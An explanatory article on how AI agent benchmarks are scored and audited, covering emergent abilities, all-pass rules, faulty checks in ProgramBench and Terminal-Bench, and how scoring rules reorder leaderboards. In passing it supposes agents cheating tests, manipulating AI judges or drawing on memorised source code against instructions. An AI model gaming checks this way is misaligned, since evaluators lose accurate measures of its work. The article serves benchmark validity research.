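Researchers argued about the steepness of the power formula before agent benchmarks were common. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, which are absent in small language models and present in large ones, and so can't be predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these sudden gains came from the way researchers scored the models. If the chance of getting each token right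 rises smoothly with a model's size, the chance of getting every token of a long answer right is roughly that probability raised to the power of the answer's length, which stays near zero and then rises sharply. They acknowledged that token errors are not independent, but the approximation reproduced the shape of the published curves.

Their clearest experiment tested four models from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With exact match, accuracy on the longer answers rose suddenly. When the researchers scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that would have to change, the improvement was gradual. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models were sometimes exactly right, at rates above chance, so the apparent zeros had come partly from using too few questions.

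They then examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified there appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives no credit for a near miss. To show that scoring alone could produce a jump, they trained small image classifiers that improved smoothly. When they gave credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly, in effect an all-pass rule with up to ten checks, the improvement appeared sudden.

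The BIG-Bench analysis is weaker than the arithmetic. It relied partly on an "emergence score" that divides the total gain by a typical step between models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the threshold for emergence, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump. Schaeffer and his co-authors claimed only to have explained some of the reported emergent abilities, not to have ruled them out altogether.

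Some critics accepted the arithmetic but thought it irrelevant. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, argued that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compared a model to an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher but who suddenly starts to clear a one-metre hurdle. Many real tasks require several things to go right together, so he thought the sudden change was partly real. Before anyone has solved a task, people also don't always know which smaller abilities it depends on.

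Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) challenged this explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On four sets of examination questions and maths problems, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. They still found a threshold on the two examination sets when they used continuous metrics, such as the probability the model gave to the right answer. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the metric explains some sudden gains but not all, since researchers have also found sharp transitions in continuous measures and in models' internal workings.

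For agent benchmarks, the two sides are compatible. A jump in an all-pass score matters to anyone who needs finished work, but it is poor evidence that the agent's underlying abilities jumped, because the scoring rule would produce a jump even if they improved steadily. If the pass rate climbed steadily over the same period, the rule is the likely cause. If the pass rate also jumped, the agent may have overcome a single cause of failure or acquired a shared skill.

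### Predicting agent scores

Wei also replied that he had seen no substantial evidence that a smooth measure could predict exact-match scores. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that such prediction was difficult even for multiple-choice questions. On one science test, the probability of the right answer closely tracked the computing power used in training for about 90% of questions. That fell to about 40% once they compared this probability with those of the listed wrong answers. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the relationship further, and using a smoother metric instead did not reverse the loss caused by the comparison.

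Predictions for agents have used broader measures of ability, such as Elo ratings, which are based on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted a model's Elo rating from its release date, and then its benchmark score from that rating. The paper forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026. This kind of method needs benchmarks on which some models already score well above zero, because if every model scores zero, the data can't be used to estimate how high a rating must be before the score starts to rise.

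Others extrapolate from the length of tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before an agent's chance of success falls to 50%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggests agents might fail at a constant rate per minute of that time, which gives the power formula with minutes in place of checks. Doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, so 0.5 would become 0.25. The formula also implies the task length for 80% success is about a third of the length for 50%. By METR's figures, it is between a sixth and a quarter, so success declines more gradually with length than it would at a constant failure rate.

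Ord later concluded that the failure rate falls as an agent gets further into a task. Zhao proves that such curves can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve.

Zhao gave two open models the same task at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, accuracy on those early steps was lower in the longer version. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. A value of *p* measured on short tasks may therefore be too high for long ones, in which case *p*ⁿ will overestimate the score. Correlation between the checks has the opposite effect.

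## Checking that the missing points can be earned

The calculations so far assume that a good enough agent could pass every check. If one check is impossible to pass, every system's all-pass score on that task is zero. The pass rate hardly changes, since a program that fails one check out of 770 still passes 99.87% of them. When the programs that come closest to passing a task all fail the same check, as the best copies of gotree did, the agents may share a weakness or the check may be unfair.

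An audit can usually tell which. It makes sense to start with the cheap steps that a machine can do:

1. Run the reference solution and confirm that it passes every check.
2. Run it many more times to find checks that pass only some of the time.
3. For each behaviour that the checks require, find out how an agent could have learned of it.
4. Have a person or another AI system attempt the task with the same materials.
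5. Read the checks that every agent fails, along with the work that failed them.

People who only read benchmarks seldom have the access to do all this, but they can look for evidence that the designers did.

### Running the reference solution

If the reference solution fails a check, something is wrong with the check, the solution or the machine. Scores on that task mean little until someone finds out which. *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, a one-page version of a checklist by Zhu and colleagues, therefore calls for benchmarks to include a solver that completes every task automatically.

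A solution that passed on release day can stop passing later. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Before release, its designers had people and AI systems review the tasks, and looked for ways to cheat. Within months, its issue trackers held more than 50 open defect reports. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that found problems in 28 tasks. In 12 of them, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a web page. Cheaper AI auditors agreed poorly about which tasks had this problem, scoring 0.21 to 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rerunning the reference solutions was more dependable, because the changes had broken all 12.

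The reference solution should also run under the same limits as the agents. Some Terminal-Bench tasks allowed so little memory, disk space or time that a correct solution could fail. The maintainers raised the tight limits so that the reference solution had at least 1.5 times what it needed.

Running the reference solution repeatedly reveals unstable checks, but it can take more runs than one might expect. Suppose 50 of a task's checks each fail 1% of the time at random, even when the program is correct. A correct program would then pass the whole task only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of the time. If the designers run the reference solution ten times and discard every check that fails, they will find about five of the 50, and a correct program's pass rate will rise only to 64%. Recording how often the reference solution passes every check is therefore useful, because that rate is roughly the highest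 score any agent can expect.

ProgramBench's version of this step has caused some concern. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* reported that every task they opened had many tests marked "gold_fail", including one task with 79, about a tenth of its tests. The designers call the original program "gold", so the commenter took the label to mean that the original fails these tests, and worried that the tests did not measure correctness.

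The commenter probably read the label correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. The marked tests appear in a list of *ignored* tests, so the label seems to mark tests that *ProgramBench* discarded because the original program did not pass them reliably. An agent can't lose points on those tests. They do suggest that the AI agent that wrote them made a lot of mistakes, and this filter catches only some kinds of mistake. For example, it would not remove a test of an undocumented command, because the original program would pass it.

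### Whether an agent could discover the requirement

The main complaint in *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* is about hidden commands. ProgramBench's test-writing agent had the source code, so a test might require something that the agents being tested have no reason to try. The post compares this to a backdoor, where a program behaves normally until it receives one particular string.

The post's real example is seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. Its tests cover two subcommands that, according to the post, are missing from the documentation the agent gets, which the test-writing agent knew. One, which the post spells "hrum", finds runs of a repeated letter, and the other, "kfreq", counts short patterns.

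ProgramBench anticipates this objection and reports that an audit of all 200 tasks found no test that used a flag or subcommand missing from the documentation. It also argues that hidden behaviour would not make a task impossible, because the agent can run the original program with any input and see what a test expects by running the same command. If the agent does not think of that command, the paper regards this as a lack of thoroughness, which the benchmark is supposed to measure.

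The evidence favors the post over the audit, at least for seqtk. If the two subcommands are also missing from the program's help text, the audit's count of zero is wrong. But one example is not evidence about the other 199 tasks. The designers could settle the question by publishing a list of every command the tests use and where an agent could read about it.

An agent can observe a command's output only if it already knows the command, which weakens the argument that agents can observe everything. It could try to guess the names with a script. There are 456,976 possible names of four lower-case letters and about 11.9 million of five, so trying them all at 1,000 a second would take under three and a half hours, and ProgramBench allows six hours. "Impossible" is therefore too strong, and the post describes hidden behaviour as making a task incredibly hard, not literally impossible. But an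 agent that found kfreq this way would have shown a willingness to guess, not skill at building software. The designers agree that such tests could encourage aimless probing.

An agent might also remember the subcommands from seeing seqtk's source code in training. Earning the point that way would go against the instructions, which tell agents to rely only on what they observe, even if they recognise the program.

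The two subcommands are obscure but could affect scores more than expected. The designers class seqtk as one of the 28 easy tasks, based on its size and the number of other packages it needs. Agents can be expected to complete such tasks first, but under the all-pass rule a copy without the two subcommands gets no credit.

Models have now resolved some of the tasks, so the post's title no longer holds for the whole benchmark. John Yang, one of ProgramBench's designers, told Snorkel AI that people had also called SWE-bench impossible when it came out. Models went on to solve most of the vetted version. But OpenAI found many broken tasks in its successor, so rising scores do not prove that agents can earn every point.

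The designers did take other precautions. They left out programs that need the internet, such as a chess client that connects to an online server. They gave agents the images, audio and other unusual files that the tests use, since an agent might not be able to make its own. They also identified five tasks where rounding could make a correct copy's output differ from the original's, and found no tests that depended on the rounding.

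They decided against judging which behaviours were reasonable to test, because they found the line between meaningful behaviour and accidents of implementation too subjective. The eighth decimal place is vital in calculating a satellite's path and irrelevant in many other programs. That is a fair reason not to delete tests by taste. An auditor can still record how an agent could learn of each requirement:

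- from the instructions or documentation
- from a visible example
- from an obvious experiment, such as entering an invalid date
- only by guessing or by remembering the source code

Recalculating the all-pass score without the checks in the last group shows how many points were lost because of those checks alone. For seqtk, this means looking for a copy that passes every test except those of the two hidden subcommands. If none does, no agent has yet lost the point because of those subcommands alone.

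### Having someone attempt the task

The original program proves that a correct program exists, but its developers had far more information than the agent gets. A successful attempt using only the agent's materials is much better evidence that the missing points can be earned. ProgramBench includes no formal human study. It estimates that an average task could take a person or team days, weeks or even months, which makes such a study very expensive.

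MirrorCode's developers put more effort into choosing fair programs. Epoch AI describes the tasks as "difficult, but fair" and says that agents have enough information to complete them, because the documentation, the runnable program and the example tests together act as a precise specification. According to *ProgramBench*, the developers vetted each of the four programs in an early version by hand. They chose programs that seemed feasible for a human engineer to rebuild under similar constraints, and whose behaviour was close to a written specification. Such vetting is much easier for four programs, or even 25, than for 200.

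Even so, people find the tasks very hard. An engineer who attempted some of MirrorCode's tasks by hand could not recall ever getting a perfect final score. The engineer usually generated large numbers of random inputs and looked for differences between the copy and the original. Most programs have bugs, and an exact copy has to reproduce them, so the engineer had to work out what caused each bug and sometimes spoil a clean design to produce the same wrong values. Differences in rounding or language settings between machines also caused trouble. The engineer said that removing unfair programs was a large part of the work of creating MirrorCode.

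A competent engineer's failure does not show that the tasks are unfair, because AI agents have since produced perfect copies of most of MirrorCode's programs. One complete success without cheating, by any person or system, proves that a task can be done, whereas a failure may only mean that the person ran out of time or patience. Designers who cannot afford months of human work could have an engineer attempt the task with AI help, or give another agent a much larger budget.

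In Buchanan and colleagues' tests on the repaired Terminal-Bench, more than half of the failed runs had reached the time limit. GPT 5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in OpenAI's Codex CLI than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's basic scaffold, but most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long. The model could therefore earn many of the points it had missed in Terminus-2 when it had more time.

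### Reading the checks that every agent fails

The last step takes the most judgement, because a hard task and a faulty one can both have a pass rate near zero. The Terminal-Bench audit shows how to tell them apart. In 16 of the 28 defective tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. The tests might demand something the instructions never mentioned, or reject work that followed the instructions. One task, query-optimize, required the agent to leave a database file byte-for-byte identical, but its instructions did not say so.

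The maintainers released the repaired tasks as Terminal-Bench 2.1. Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 combinations of model and scaffold on both versions. The table shows the average pass rates for the five tasks with the largest increases and two with decreases.

| Task | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | What the maintainers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% | Tests |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% | Instructions, environment, tests and resource limits |
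| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0% | 66.7% | Tests |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% | Instructions and tests |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0% | 66.7% | Instructions and memory limit |
| query-optimize | 50.0% | 43.3% | Instructions and time limit |
| overfull-hbox | 53.3% | 36.7% | Reference solution |

In polyglot-c-py, the agent has to write a single file that works as both C and Python. The old tests often rejected valid solutions, and when the maintainers changed only the tests, the pass rate rose from 5% to 80%. The earlier rate had made this look like one of the hardest tasks in the benchmark. The five biggest rises account for about 63% of all the change in pass rates across the 28 tasks.

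Most of the other low scores reflected real difficulty. No agent had passed filter-js-from-html in version 2.0, and the pass rate rose only to 6.7% after the repair. The rate for make-doom-for-mips fell from 6.7% to 1.7%. Deleting every task with a score near zero would have removed hard but valid tasks along with the faulty ones. It is better to check whether the failed work does what the instructions ask.

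Ten of the 28 pass rates fell. The largest fall was in overfull-hbox. A faulty set-up had left its old tests with no correct answer to compare against, so they accepted work that the repaired tests reject. Most of the other falls were a few points and may be due to chance. The pass rate for query-optimize fell even though the new instructions include the database requirement, which should, if anything, make the task easier.

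Together, the changes in these 28 pass rates would raise the average score across all 89 tasks by about four points. Individual systems' scores changed by up to 12 points and their leaderboard positions by up to three places, although the overall order stayed much the same. The two weakest systems scored lower after the repairs. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so agents that could not do them anyway gained little.

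A mismatch between a task's instructions and its tests can be fixed by changing either one. The AI company Z.ai, which published a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0 before 2.1 came out, usually rewrote the instructions to state what the tests required. The maintainers of 2.1 more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because stating what the tests check can give away part of the answer. Their approach seems better when the extra requirement was accidental, but if the requirement matters, such as leaving a database unchanged, the instructions should state it.

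AI systems can help with the reading but can't replace it. The AI auditors flagged 71% of the tasks on the final list of repairs, but 43% of the tasks they flagged were not on the list. These figures probably overstate the auditors' accuracy, because their reports helped create the list. The researchers also tried the method on 34 tasks from a draft of another benchmark, Harbor-Index, and people then reviewed every task. The auditors flagged 14 tasks, and the reviewers confirmed faults in 12 of them. But the auditors missed a wrong reference answer and two bugs in shared grading code that affected 13 tasks. Such bugs make rewards correlate across tasks for reasons unrelated to the agents.

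It also helps to read runs where similar systems get very different results. The commenter who found the "gold_fail" labels noticed a ProgramBench task on which Claude Opus 4.7 passed 2.9% of the tests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 71.5%, and concluded that something must be broken. That may be right, but each model had only one run, and a program that does not build fails nearly every test. The build log would show whether Opus's program failed to build.

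### Checks that pass work they should fail

A search for unearned zeros finds only the faults that lower scores, but faulty checks can also raise scores, as in overfull-hbox. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues covers both kinds of fault and distinguishes two properties. A benchmark has *task validity* when an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the skill the task is meant to measure. It has *outcome validity* when passing the checks means that the agent completed the task.

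The advice on outcome validity depends on what the agent produces:

- **Code:** People should verify the tests, and designers should measure how much of the program the tests exercise and remove unstable results.
- **Changes to a database or file system:** The checks should accept every end state that a successful agent could produce. They should also look at things that the agent ought to have left alone, and be demanding enough that a trivial change cannot pass.
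- **Written answers:** An agent should not be able to pass by guessing or by listing every possible answer. A search for the right phrase must also notice a "not" in front of it.
- **Work marked by an AI judge:** Designers should show that the judge is accurate, consistent and in agreement with people, and that agents cannot easily manipulate it.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with outcome validity in seven and with task validity in seven. SWE-bench Verified was one of the benchmarks whose tests accepted incorrect work. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which agents passed its tests without a correct patch on 5.2% of tasks. Systems near the top of a leaderboard often have similar scores, so these errors made 24% of the top 50 positions wrong.

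Tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents, had a more basic problem. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to refuse, and the benchmark counts the task as a success if the agent changes nothing. An agent that returns empty responses therefore passes all of these tasks. It scored 38%, above the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o, even though it could not look up a booking or read a rule.

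An all-pass rule doesn't help here, because doing nothing satisfies every check these tasks have. Designers could add a check that the agent tells the customer why it refused. They should also run an agent that does nothing and publish its score, as *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* recommends, along with a human result. ProgramBench tried the same idea on individual tests. On average, a dummy program passed 18.5% of the tests without the automatic filter for weak tests and 3.7% with it.

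On tasks with many checks, the all-pass rule makes wrongly strict checks more damaging than wrongly lenient ones. A single check that rejects correct work removes the whole point, while one that accepts faulty work affects the score only if the run passes every other check. Lenient checks therefore matter most on tasks with few checks. A benchmark can also contain both kinds of fault, and a plausible average score does not rule them out. Zhu and colleagues found wrongly strict checks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use. The checks relied on the layout of live websites, and changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section. As a result, UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on the benchmark, scored 28 percentage points too low in that section.

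## Finding out whether the scoring rule changes the ranking

Changing the scoring rule, like repairing Terminal-Bench, can change the scores a lot but the ranking only a little. Anyone who has the result of every check can test for this by rescoring the saved runs under several rules, without running an agent again.

### Rescoring saved runs

The analyst needs a table with one row per run, giving the system, the task and the result of each check. Runs that crashed or timed out stay in the table with every check failed, since leaving them out would flatter the systems that crash most. Each run then gets a score under each rule. The analyst averages a system's scores on each task, then averages over the tasks, and can ask:

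- Do the scores change?
- Does the order of the systems change?
- Can the benchmark still tell the best systems apart?

Suppose three systems each attempt ten tasks once. System P passes every check on three tasks and none on the other seven. System Q passes every check on two tasks and 80% of the checks on each of the other eight. System R passes 40% of the checks on every task.

| System | All-pass score | Mean pass rate | Share of runs passing at least half the checks |
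|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Q | 0.20 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| R | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Order | P, Q, R | Q, R, P | Q, P, R |

Three rules give three orders. The cumulative curves of pass rates, described earlier, show which systems can change places. Q's curve is never below R's, so no rule that gives at least as much credit for a higher pass rate can put R ahead of Q. P's curve crosses both of the others, so P's position depends on the rule. (P's all-pass lead over Q is also a single task, which could easily be luck.)

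Researchers often summarise the agreement between two orders with Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If *n* systems have no ties and *d* is the number of places each one moves, then:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The same ρ can reflect different amounts of reordering, depending on the number of systems. When two adjacent systems swap places, ρ falls to 0.9 with five systems but only to 0.998 with 18. It is therefore useful to also count the pairs that change order.

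### Large changes in scores, small changes in order

*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) combines 923,158 records from 30 agent benchmarks in a common format. The records cover 11,891 tasks, 71,969 checks and 745 agents, each a pairing of a model with a scaffold. Most of the data came from public releases. For six benchmarks with little public data, the researchers made new runs at a cost of about $10,000.

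Three of the benchmarks provided several check results per task, so the researchers could rescore their runs. HarveyAI-Lab consists of legal tasks with 23 to 194 checks each, all judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6. TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and τ²-bench tests agents that deal with customers. The researchers compared the all-pass rule with the mean pass rate and with a rule that counts a run as successful if it passes at least half its checks. They also counted near-passes, runs that pass at least 80% but not all of their checks.

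| | HarveyAI-Lab | τ²-bench | TheAgentCompany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Average checks per task | 60 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| All-pass score | 0.2% | 80.0% | 15.1% |
| Mean pass rate | 29.3% | 89.2% | 34.0% |
| Runs passing at least half | 30.3% | 98.5% | 35.2% |
| Near-passes | 8.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| ρ between all-pass and mean pass rate | 0.975 | 1.000 | 0.986 |

The rule changes the scores most on HarveyAI-Lab, where near-passes are almost 50 times as common as full passes, but about 70% of runs there pass fewer than half their checks, so most failures are not close. The near-pass figures for the other two benchmarks are weak evidence about their agents. A run that fails one check can pass 80% only if the task has at least five checks, and most tasks in τ²-bench have one or two.

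Krsteski and colleagues conclude that the scoring rules greatly change the scores but leave the order broadly stable, though they say they had too few agents to generalise. On HarveyAI-Lab, the correlation among five agents was 0.975, which is what a single tie produces if the rest of the order is the same, so probably no pair changed places. But each of those agents made only one run per task, so an all-pass score of 0.17% means fewer than ten full passes between them, which is very little evidence for ranking five agents. On TheAgentCompany, a correlation of 0.986 could result from about seven swaps between neighbouring agents.

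The ranking probably also stayed the same because the HarveyAI-Lab runs compared models of quite different strength, from GPT-4o and GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much stronger model is likely to do better under any sensible rule. Readers of a leaderboard usually care about systems with similar scores, which a new rule can reorder most easily.

### When a few tasks decide the order

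GSO (102 tasks) and SWE-fficiency (498 tasks) both test whether agents can make existing software run faster without breaking it. Both compare the agent's patch with a reference patch by human developers, but they score the comparison differently. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines how this difference affects the rankings.

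GSO counts a patch as a success if it is correct and at least as fast as the reference patch. Anything slower gets nothing. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the reference patch's speedup, so a ratio of 1 means that the agent matched the developers. It then takes the *harmonic mean* of the ratios, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of the ratios' reciprocals. A floor of 0.001 replaces any lower ratio. For *N* tasks with ratios *r*₁ to *r*ₙ:

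score = *N* / (1/max(*r*₁, 0.001) + … + 1/max(*r*ₙ, 0.001))

Suppose system X matches the reference speedup on three of four tasks and gets the floor score of 0.001 on the fourth, while system Y reaches a quarter of the reference speedup on all four. X's reciprocals are 1, 1, 1 and 1,000, so its score is 4/1,003, or about 0.004. Y's reciprocals are all 4, so its score is 4/16, or 0.25.

| Rule | X: 1, 1, 1, 0.001 | Y: 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
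|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks matching the reference | 75% | 0% |
| Ordinary mean | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Harmonic mean, floor of 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.25 |
| Harmonic mean, floor of 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The harmonic mean gives Y a score more than 60 times X's, although X matched the developers on most of the tasks and Y matched them on none. The argument for this method is that running times add up, so someone who runs all four programs one after another waits mostly for the slowest. That argument is weaker for a leaderboard, because a benchmark's tasks come from unrelated projects that nobody runs in sequence.

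Even on a large benchmark, one very low result can greatly reduce a system's score. If a system matched the reference on 497 of SWE-fficiency's tasks and received the floor value on the remaining one, its score would be 0.33 instead of 1. In the real results, each submission's worst ten tasks account for 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum that determines its score. Claude Opus 4.5 had a ratio of 0.00134 on one task, which accounts for 33.6% of its sum. If it had matched the reference on that task, with its other results unchanged, its score would have risen from 0.225 to about 0.34.

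Chen and colleagues compared eight submissions that appear on both leaderboards, all using the OpenHands scaffold. They also rescored SWE-fficiency with a floor of 0.5, which limits how much one bad task can lower a submission's score.

| Model | GSO rank | SWE-fficiency rank | SWE-fficiency rank with floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
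| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The official leaderboards order 9 of the 28 pairs of submissions differently, and their rank correlation is 0.45. Raising the floor changes six of the eight SWE-fficiency ranks and brings the order much closer to GSO's. Based on the ranks in the table, the correlation rises to 0.90 and the number of pairs ordered differently falls to three. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from the penalty for very bad results on individual tasks. The researchers do not recommend 0.5 as the right floor, and eight submissions are too few to settle what it should be.

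The tasks matter as well as the rule. When the researchers applied GSO's rule to both benchmarks, the rankings still differed on six pairs, and when they applied SWE-fficiency's rule to both, the rankings differed on 11. The machine can matter too, particularly for a rule that requires an agent to match the reference speed. In 12 replays on four types of cloud machine, the reference patches consistently met their benchmark's standard for a valid task on only 39 of GSO's 102 tasks, compared with 411 of SWE-fficiency's 498.

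### Partial credit and different ways of failing

Partial credit can change a ranking even when no scores are extreme. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 115 tasks where an agent must judge a Reddit post, a Wikipedia edit or a customer's claim on a shopping site. The default rule gives 1 for the best action, 0.8 for an acceptable alternative (such as asking for more evidence) and 0 for anything else. The strict rule gives credit only for the best action.

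The rank correlation between the two rules was 0.94 on Reddit, 0.58 on the shopping site and 0.33 on Wikipedia. On Reddit, acceptable alternatives come in pairs, such as approving a post or taking no action, and the extra credit raised all the models' scores by similar amounts. On the shopping site, the default rule accepts "flag and monitor" in place of three different best actions, so a cautious agent can often earn 0.8 without finding the best one. Wikipedia's alternatives include flagging an edit or passing it to someone else instead of reverting it.

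The choice of scoring rule changes how two models compare on the 50 shopping tasks. The published scores imply that GPT-5.1 chose the best action five times and an acceptable alternative 14 times, while Mistral Small 4 chose the best action 13 times and an acceptable alternative five times.

| Credit for an acceptable alternative | GPT-5.1 | Mistral Small 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict rule) | 10.0% | 26.0% |
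| 0.8 (default rule) | 32.4% | 34.0% |
| 1 | 38.0% | 36.0% |

The models swap ranks when an alternative earns more than about 0.89. Statistical tests can't determine whether it should earn that much. Sakib and colleagues defend the score of 0.8 because referring a case to a person does no harm, whereas banning an innocent customer does. A company with few human reviewers might reasonably give referrals much less credit. The correlations are rough, since they come from eight models and, for Wikipedia, only 35 tasks.

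*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) reports a similar reversal among newer models. It gave four models 25 banking tasks to complete from a single set of instructions and another 25 that involve a conversation with a simulated employee. Each model attempted each task eight times. A run can earn partial credit, but failing a mandatory requirement reduces its score to zero.

| Model | Single instruction: mean score | Single instruction: full passes, out of 200 | Conversation: mean score | Conversation: full passes, out of 200 |
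|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.638 | 110 | 0.439 | 85 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.513 | 77 | 0.510 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.438 | 84 | 0.538 | 88 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.390 | 68 | 0.426 | 73 |

On the single-instruction tasks, Gemini has a higher mean score than Opus but fewer full passes. Gemini had 28 runs with partial credit, averaging about 0.91, while Opus had four. Gemini often nearly finished, whereas Opus usually either finished or scored zero. On the conversation tasks, Gemini and Sol likewise swap ranks between mean score and full passes.

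The ranking also depends on how a benchmark combines repeated attempts. Grok passed 22 of the 25 conversation tasks at least once but none on all eight attempts. Sol passed only 14 at least once but passed five on all eight. Someone who can check the results and retry might therefore prefer Grok, while someone who needs tasks done reliably would prefer Sol.

Most of these gaps could be due to chance. After allowing for the number of comparisons, Rupawalla found support only for Sol's lead on the single-instruction tasks, over Grok and Opus by mean score and over Grok by full passes. The choice of judge can also affect the order. GPT-6.1 Sol graded the published results. When Claude Opus 5.5 graded the same conversations, Gemini overtook Opus for the highest mean score, by 0.005.

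Some leaderboards publish several measures, so readers can look for such reversals themselves. Snorkel AI lists strict, iso and core solve rates for SlopCodeBench, a coding benchmark with 196 checkpoints. Among the top four entries, GPT 6 Astra leads on the strict rate with 16.33%, GPT 5.6 Sol on the iso rate with 32.14% and Claude Opus 5.5 on the core rate with 73.98%. The leaderboard is ordered by the iso rate, on which Sol leads by one checkpoint.

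### Whether the best systems can still be told apart

A stable order is of little use if the benchmark cannot distinguish the systems at the top. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) measured this in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* by counting *tiers*, groups of systems that a benchmark cannot tell apart. They went down each ranking from the leader and started a new tier whenever a system was significantly worse than the current tier's leader. More tiers among the top ten mean a finer ranking. However, neighbours on either side of a tier boundary may not differ significantly from each other.

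In September 2024, the top ten systems on the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard were spread over 19.2 percentage points and formed three tiers. By September 2026, they were within 3.6 points and formed a single tier. They still had tasks left to solve, since no system solved more than about 80% and the ten together solved 91%. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports newer and even closer scores of 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2% for the top three models, a range of four tasks out of 500.

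Dong and colleagues then tested whether pass-or-fail scoring causes such ties. They used five benchmarks that had released a numerical result for every run, such as a program's speed or a contest score. On each task, they compared that result with a *baseline*, which earns nothing, and a stronger *reference*, such as the median human contestant or an expert's patch. They rescored the runs in three ways:

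- **Pass or fail:** 1 for reaching the reference and 0 otherwise.
- **Capped partial credit:** a score that rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the reference and then stops.
- **Open-ended credit:** a score that continues to rise beyond the reference, up to 3.

For quantities such as speed, the open-ended score is a ratio of logarithms. If *J* is the agent's result:

score = log(*J* / baseline) / log(reference / baseline)

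Invalid results and results below the baseline score 0. Suppose the reference makes a program four times as fast as the baseline. An agent that makes the program twice as fast scores 0.5, one that makes it four times as fast scores 1, and one that makes it 16 times as fast scores 2. Pass-or-fail scoring gives these agents 0, 1 and 1, and capped partial credit gives them 0.5, 1 and 1.

The table shows the number of tiers among the top ten, or among all seven models for SWE-fficiency.

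| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Pass or fail | Capped partial credit | Open-ended credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (data-science competitions) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | not available |

ALE-Bench's continuous score separates its top ten models into three tiers. Pass-or-fail scoring merges the tiers into one, and partial credit up to the reference leaves them merged because nearly all the leading models have reached it. Five of them matched the median human on 39 of the 40 problems, so their differences lie above the reference, where partial credit stops. All three tiers returned when the researchers kept pass-or-fail scoring below the reference and gave extra credit only above it.

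Giving partial credit for results below the reference increased the number of tiers only on SWE-fficiency, where it separated models that fell short by different amounts. The benchmark's official score, the harmonic mean, put all seven models in one tier. A continuous score can therefore separate systems less well than a pass-or-fail score if the averaging method gives a few failures too much weight.

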